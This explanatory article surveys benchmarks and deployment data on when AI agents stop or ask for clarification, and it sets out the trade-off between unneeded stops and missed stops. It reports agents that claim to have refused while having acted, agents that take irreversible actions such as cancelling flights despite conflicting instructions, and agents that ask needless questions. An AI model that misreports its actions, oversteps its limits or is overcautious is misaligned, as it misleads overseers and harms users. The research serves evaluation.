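Measuring how often an assistant asks about unclear requests shows only how often it fails to ask when it should, not how often it asks unnecessarily. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask, compared several methods on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Methods that asked about similar shares of the vague instructions could differ substantially in how often they made the right decision overall.

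Here are invented results for three assistants on 100 pairs. The mixed assistant acts on the most likely reading when little is at stake and otherwise follows the skeptical rule.

| Assistant | Unneeded stops | Missed stops | Right decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| credulous | 2 | 80 | 118 |
| skeptical | 40 | 5 | 155 |
| mixed | 12 | 25 | 163 |

The mixed assistant makes the most right decisions, but that count treats both errors as equally bad. If an unneeded stop costs 1 point, the totals depend on the cost of a missed stop:

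| Cost of a missed stop | Credulous | Skeptical | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40.5 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 82 | 45 | 37 |
| 10 | 802 | 90 | 262 |

Each assistant ranks first in one row. The credulous one suits work where a wrong guess is quick to fix, such as choosing a font. Once a missed stop does more than 1.4 times as much harm as an unneeded one, the skeptical assistant's mistakes do the least harm overall.

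That figure also depends on the mix of tasks. If only one in ten real requests is unclear, the skeptical assistant has many more chances to stop unnecessarily, and it does better than the mixed one only when a missed stop is more than 12.6 times as bad as an unnecessary one. A designer should therefore weight the test's two error rates by how often users send clear and unclear requests.

### Agents that should have stopped

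The AgentAbstain benchmark, which Liu and colleagues released in July 2026, contains 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, an agent should carry out one task and stop on the other. The two tasks differ in the request, the state of the environment or one tool. To pass the task where it should stop, the agent has to explicitly refuse or ask a question. The agents work in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools, 176 of which can change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

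About half the pairs call for an action and the rest for information. When the task calls for an action, a program checks whether the agent took it, and a language model judges whether the final message amounts to going ahead or stopping. The agent passes only if both checks show the right behavior. Information tasks are graded on the final message alone.

The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25 percent on average. The table shows the average score of 17 models in each of the eight scenarios.

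| Reason to stop | When the agent can notice it | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| a necessary detail is missing | before starting | 51% |
| the requested action is ambiguous | before starting | 39% |
| the instructions conflict | before starting | 33% |
| the action has high stakes | before starting | 36% |
| the tools can't do the job | before starting | 67% |
| an important tool fails | while working | 56% |
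| pieces of evidence conflict | while working | 28% |
| a new risk appears | while working | 55% |

Agents were best at noticing that they lacked a tool. They did worst when evidence conflicted, for example when a file's metadata listed its version as 2024 but a registry listed it as 2025. On average, they passed 81 percent of the tasks where they should act and 59 percent of those where they should stop. They were about as likely to stop when acting would change something as when the user only wanted information.

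Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for the best paired accuracy, at 59.5 and 59.4 percent, but their errors were different. Gemini failed 9.5 percent of the tasks where it should act and 34.6 percent of those where it should stop. Opus failed 23.5 and 21.0 percent, respectively. The two are about equally good if both kinds of failure are equally harmful, but Opus is clearly better where failing to stop does more damage. Some of Opus's failures to act may have had causes other than caution.

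On tasks where the agent should stop, it went ahead without objecting in 20 percent of runs. In another 18 percent, it held back but never told the user anything was wrong. In 2.6 percent, it acted and then reported that it had refused. Seven models canceled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74 percent of the failures where the reason to stop appeared during the work, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output.

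Each model attempted each task only once, and stronger models have come out since. Still, Liu and colleagues found that a model that passed one task in a pair was no more likely to pass the other, so better general ability alone may not fix the problem.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

An agent might fail to stop when it should because it doesn't see the ambiguity, or because it sees the ambiguity and carries on. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these two causes. Ten models answered 1,000 trivia questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Human annotators had marked 575 of the questions as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version.

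| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked when given Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

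On average, the ten models asked for clarification on 1.2 percent of ambiguous questions, and on 0.4 percent when they also received related Wikipedia passages. A passage about one film version supplies an answer but doesn't show that the user meant that version.

The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the first column suggests, because six of the ten also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called clear questions ambiguous nearly as often as it did ambiguous ones. On average, the models called 62 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous and 49 percent of the clear ones. With the passages, the figures were 59 and 39 percent. The models got better at telling the two apart, so worse recognition can't explain why they asked less.

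The prompt also discouraged asking by instructing the models to answer. Picking the most obvious reading of a trivia question does little harm. All ten models are old, and the result would matter more if it held for current models doing work with serious consequences.

### Software tasks with missing details

Researchers can measure how much a missing detail hurts performance on programming tasks, because automated tests can check the finished code. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reduce each of 500 software problem reports to a vague summary. Coding agents then worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report.

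Every model solved more problems when its instructions required it to question this user than when it had only the summary, with increases of up to 74 percent. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full report, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54 percent as many.

In a second experiment, asking was optional and the agents received a mix of full reports and summaries. Some instructions merely allowed questions, some told the agent to check that it had everything it needed, and some said asking was critical to success. Each cell shows the unneeded-stop rate followed by the missed-stop rate.

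| Model | Questions allowed | Told to check | Told that asking is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

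Firmer instructions to ask mostly made Llama ask about everything, clear or not. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less accurate on full reports but much more accurate on summaries. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. DeepSeek-v2 asked less the more it was encouraged to ask, so a designer can't assume that a prompt tuned on one model will work on another.

Later studies tested longer tasks and newer models. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deleted one or two details from tasks that use many software tools. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) put three to five gaps into each programming or database task and kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without help. One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

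| Test | Model | All details | Details missing, no questions | Details missing, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues, one deletion | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 74% |
| Pu and colleagues, two deletions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 81% |
| Pu and colleagues, two deletions | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 40% | 77% |
| Trinh and colleagues, databases | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 5% or less | 39% |
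| Trinh and colleagues, databases | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 5% or less | 17% |
| Trinh and colleagues, programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 5% or less | 9% |

Asking recovered most of the loss when Pu and colleagues deleted two details, but much less in Trinh and colleagues' test, partly because an agent must fill every gap to pass their tasks. An agent with an 80 percent chance of filling each of four gaps would pass only about 41 percent of the time. Many of the gaps also become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11 percent when it had only the written request. A test that allows questions only at the start would miss most of an agent's ability to resolve gaps.

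An agent's performance depends on which information is missing, as well as how much. When Huang and colleagues compared 20 combinations of model and harness (the software that runs a model's tool calls), agents with full instructions succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs. An ambiguous goal reduced that to 25.0 percent and a missing goal to 12.5 percent. With no constraints stated, agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks but broke an unstated rule in every task they finished. A test that checked only whether agents finished the tasks would have missed these violations.

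Agents also guess when they can't tell which object the user means. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 2,208 requests to maintain software systems, some of which named their target more clearly than others. When a request gave the target's full name, 68 percent of the agents' actions were right and within the intended limits. That fell to 9 percent when the request used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. The agents still acted on about 60 percent of the vaguest requests, compared with 71 percent of the clearest.

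Agents acted about as often when a mistake could spread through a shared or live system (64.0 percent of requests) as when it would stay contained (65.5 percent). The harness mattered more: the same OpenAI model asked a question in 32 percent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex and 11 percent in the OpenCode harness. Designers should therefore test the whole product, since a model's score in one harness may not carry over to another.

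### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
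|---|---|---|---|
| to offer a choice of approaches | 35% | to correct Claude or add technical background | 32% |
| to collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| to clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | they had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| to request credentials or access | 12% | they wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
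| to get approval before acting | 11% | to change the requirements | 5% |

These figures don't measure either error rate, because nobody ran a clear version of each vague request for comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The 32 percent of interruptions that supplied context or corrections probably include some where Claude should have asked a question, but they would also include some that supplied facts nobody could have known to ask about. Claude did the classifying, and the sessions come from one company's product.

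An assistant that fails to ask a question can take several wrong steps before the user can object. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each message from a user led to about ten actions on average. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

Most of these steps are probably easy to undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of tool calls were irreversible in a separate sample of nearly a million made by agents running on its models. Missed stops are therefore worth reporting separately for reversible and irreversible actions, because an average over all tasks would hide the few cases where the skeptical rule matters most.

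### Problems with the tests

Simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones. In Tang and colleagues' planning experiments, people correcting a wrong plan left out the necessary fact far more often than a language model playing the same role. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say their simulated user may be too cooperative, although it replies "I don't have that information" when the original report doesn't contain the answer. Trinh and colleagues use a stricter simulated human, which answers "irrelevant question" unless the agent asks about a specific gap.

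*ClarEval* (2026) uses scripted replies, some of which give only part of the information or introduce a new ambiguity. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) checks whether results change when a different model plays the user or the agent has a different limit on interaction. Huang and colleagues don't use simulated users. When an agent asks a question, they replace the agent's score with its average score on the fully specified task. This makes agents easier to compare, but it assumes that one question always gets the agent everything it needs, so it probably overstates the benefit of asking.

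People also disagree about which requests are ambiguous. Deleting a detail doesn't always make a request unclear, because the agent may be able to work the detail out, or the shorter request may be a complete task on its own. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" without the age range becomes "find all users", which needs no clarification.

Pu and colleagues run agents on each altered task and label the task by the results. If every attempt fails, the missing detail is critical. If some attempts succeed and the outcomes vary, they call the task divergent, and if every attempt succeeds, the deletion was harmless. Of 233 altered office tasks, 15 had harmless deletions and 18 were new tasks, so labeling all 233 as unclear would have been wrong about 14 percent of the time. The labels depend on the agents used, however. A stronger agent might infer a detail that the others could not, and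 the test would then require that agent to ask a question it doesn't need to ask.

Human review is the other safeguard. Liu and colleagues had three people check 100 of their pairs, and each judged 94 to 98 of them well designed. These ratings suggest that the pairs are good overall, but a reviewer who already knows the intended answer may find a request clearer, or more obviously unclear, than a user would.

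Most of these tests also accept only one reading as correct, so an agent can pass by guessing. Trinh and colleagues make this less likely by choosing gaps with too many possible answers to guess. Their score combines the share of gaps that the agent resolves with the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that fills four of five gaps by asking 50 questions gets only 14.5 out of 100.

Repeating each task also reveals lucky successes. Huang and colleagues ran every unclear task three times. With DeepSeek's V4 Flash model, agents succeeded at least once on 40 percent of the tasks but all three times on only 11 percent. Repetition doesn't reveal luck when an agent makes the same lucky guess every time, perhaps because it saw the original task in training.

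Accepting only one correct answer can also be unfair to careful agents. Ji and colleagues concede that their scoring may not credit a reasonable alternative to the one action they marked as safe. An assistant told to "clear out the old reports" might fail such a test by moving the drafts to a holding area, although that step is right under every reading. The ABD benchmark checks conclusions against every way of filling in the missing information, but its puzzles never let the model ask questions. A fairer test of the skeptical rule would list the actions that every reading permits and credit any of them.

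### What to look for in the logs

A team without a benchmark can still look for both faults in its agent's logs, which record the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its replies in order. These signs suggest that the agent acts too readily:

- A search returns several objects that fit the user's words, and the agent changes one of them without mentioning the others.
- The agent notes a conflict or restriction and then carries on as if it had dealt with it. Liu and colleagues saw GPT-5.4 read out a label marking material as confidential and embargoed just before producing that material.
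- The agent makes a permanent change first and runs the check that could have ruled it out afterwards.
- The final message says the agent refused or stopped, but the log contains the action.
- Users often undo its work or interrupt to say which file, account or version they meant.

Other signs suggest that it stops too readily:

- The answer to its question was already in the request or in a file it had opened, or one of its tools could have found it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw some models ask for details that they could have found in the code, while the Claude Sonnet models usually looked there first.
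- It asks the same questions whatever the task. Claude Haiku 3.5 followed a fixed template of three.
- Users reply "either is fine" or repeat their original request.
- Its next step would have been the same whatever the user answered.
- It ends with a plan or a trial run, and neither finishes the job nor asks for anything. Ji and colleagues found that one agent did this in 26 percent of runs and asked a question in only 11 percent.

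Reviewers should read a random sample of successful runs as well as the runs users complained about. If an agent picks one of three matching files and happens to be right, its log shows the same behavior as if it had picked the wrong one, but no user will report it.
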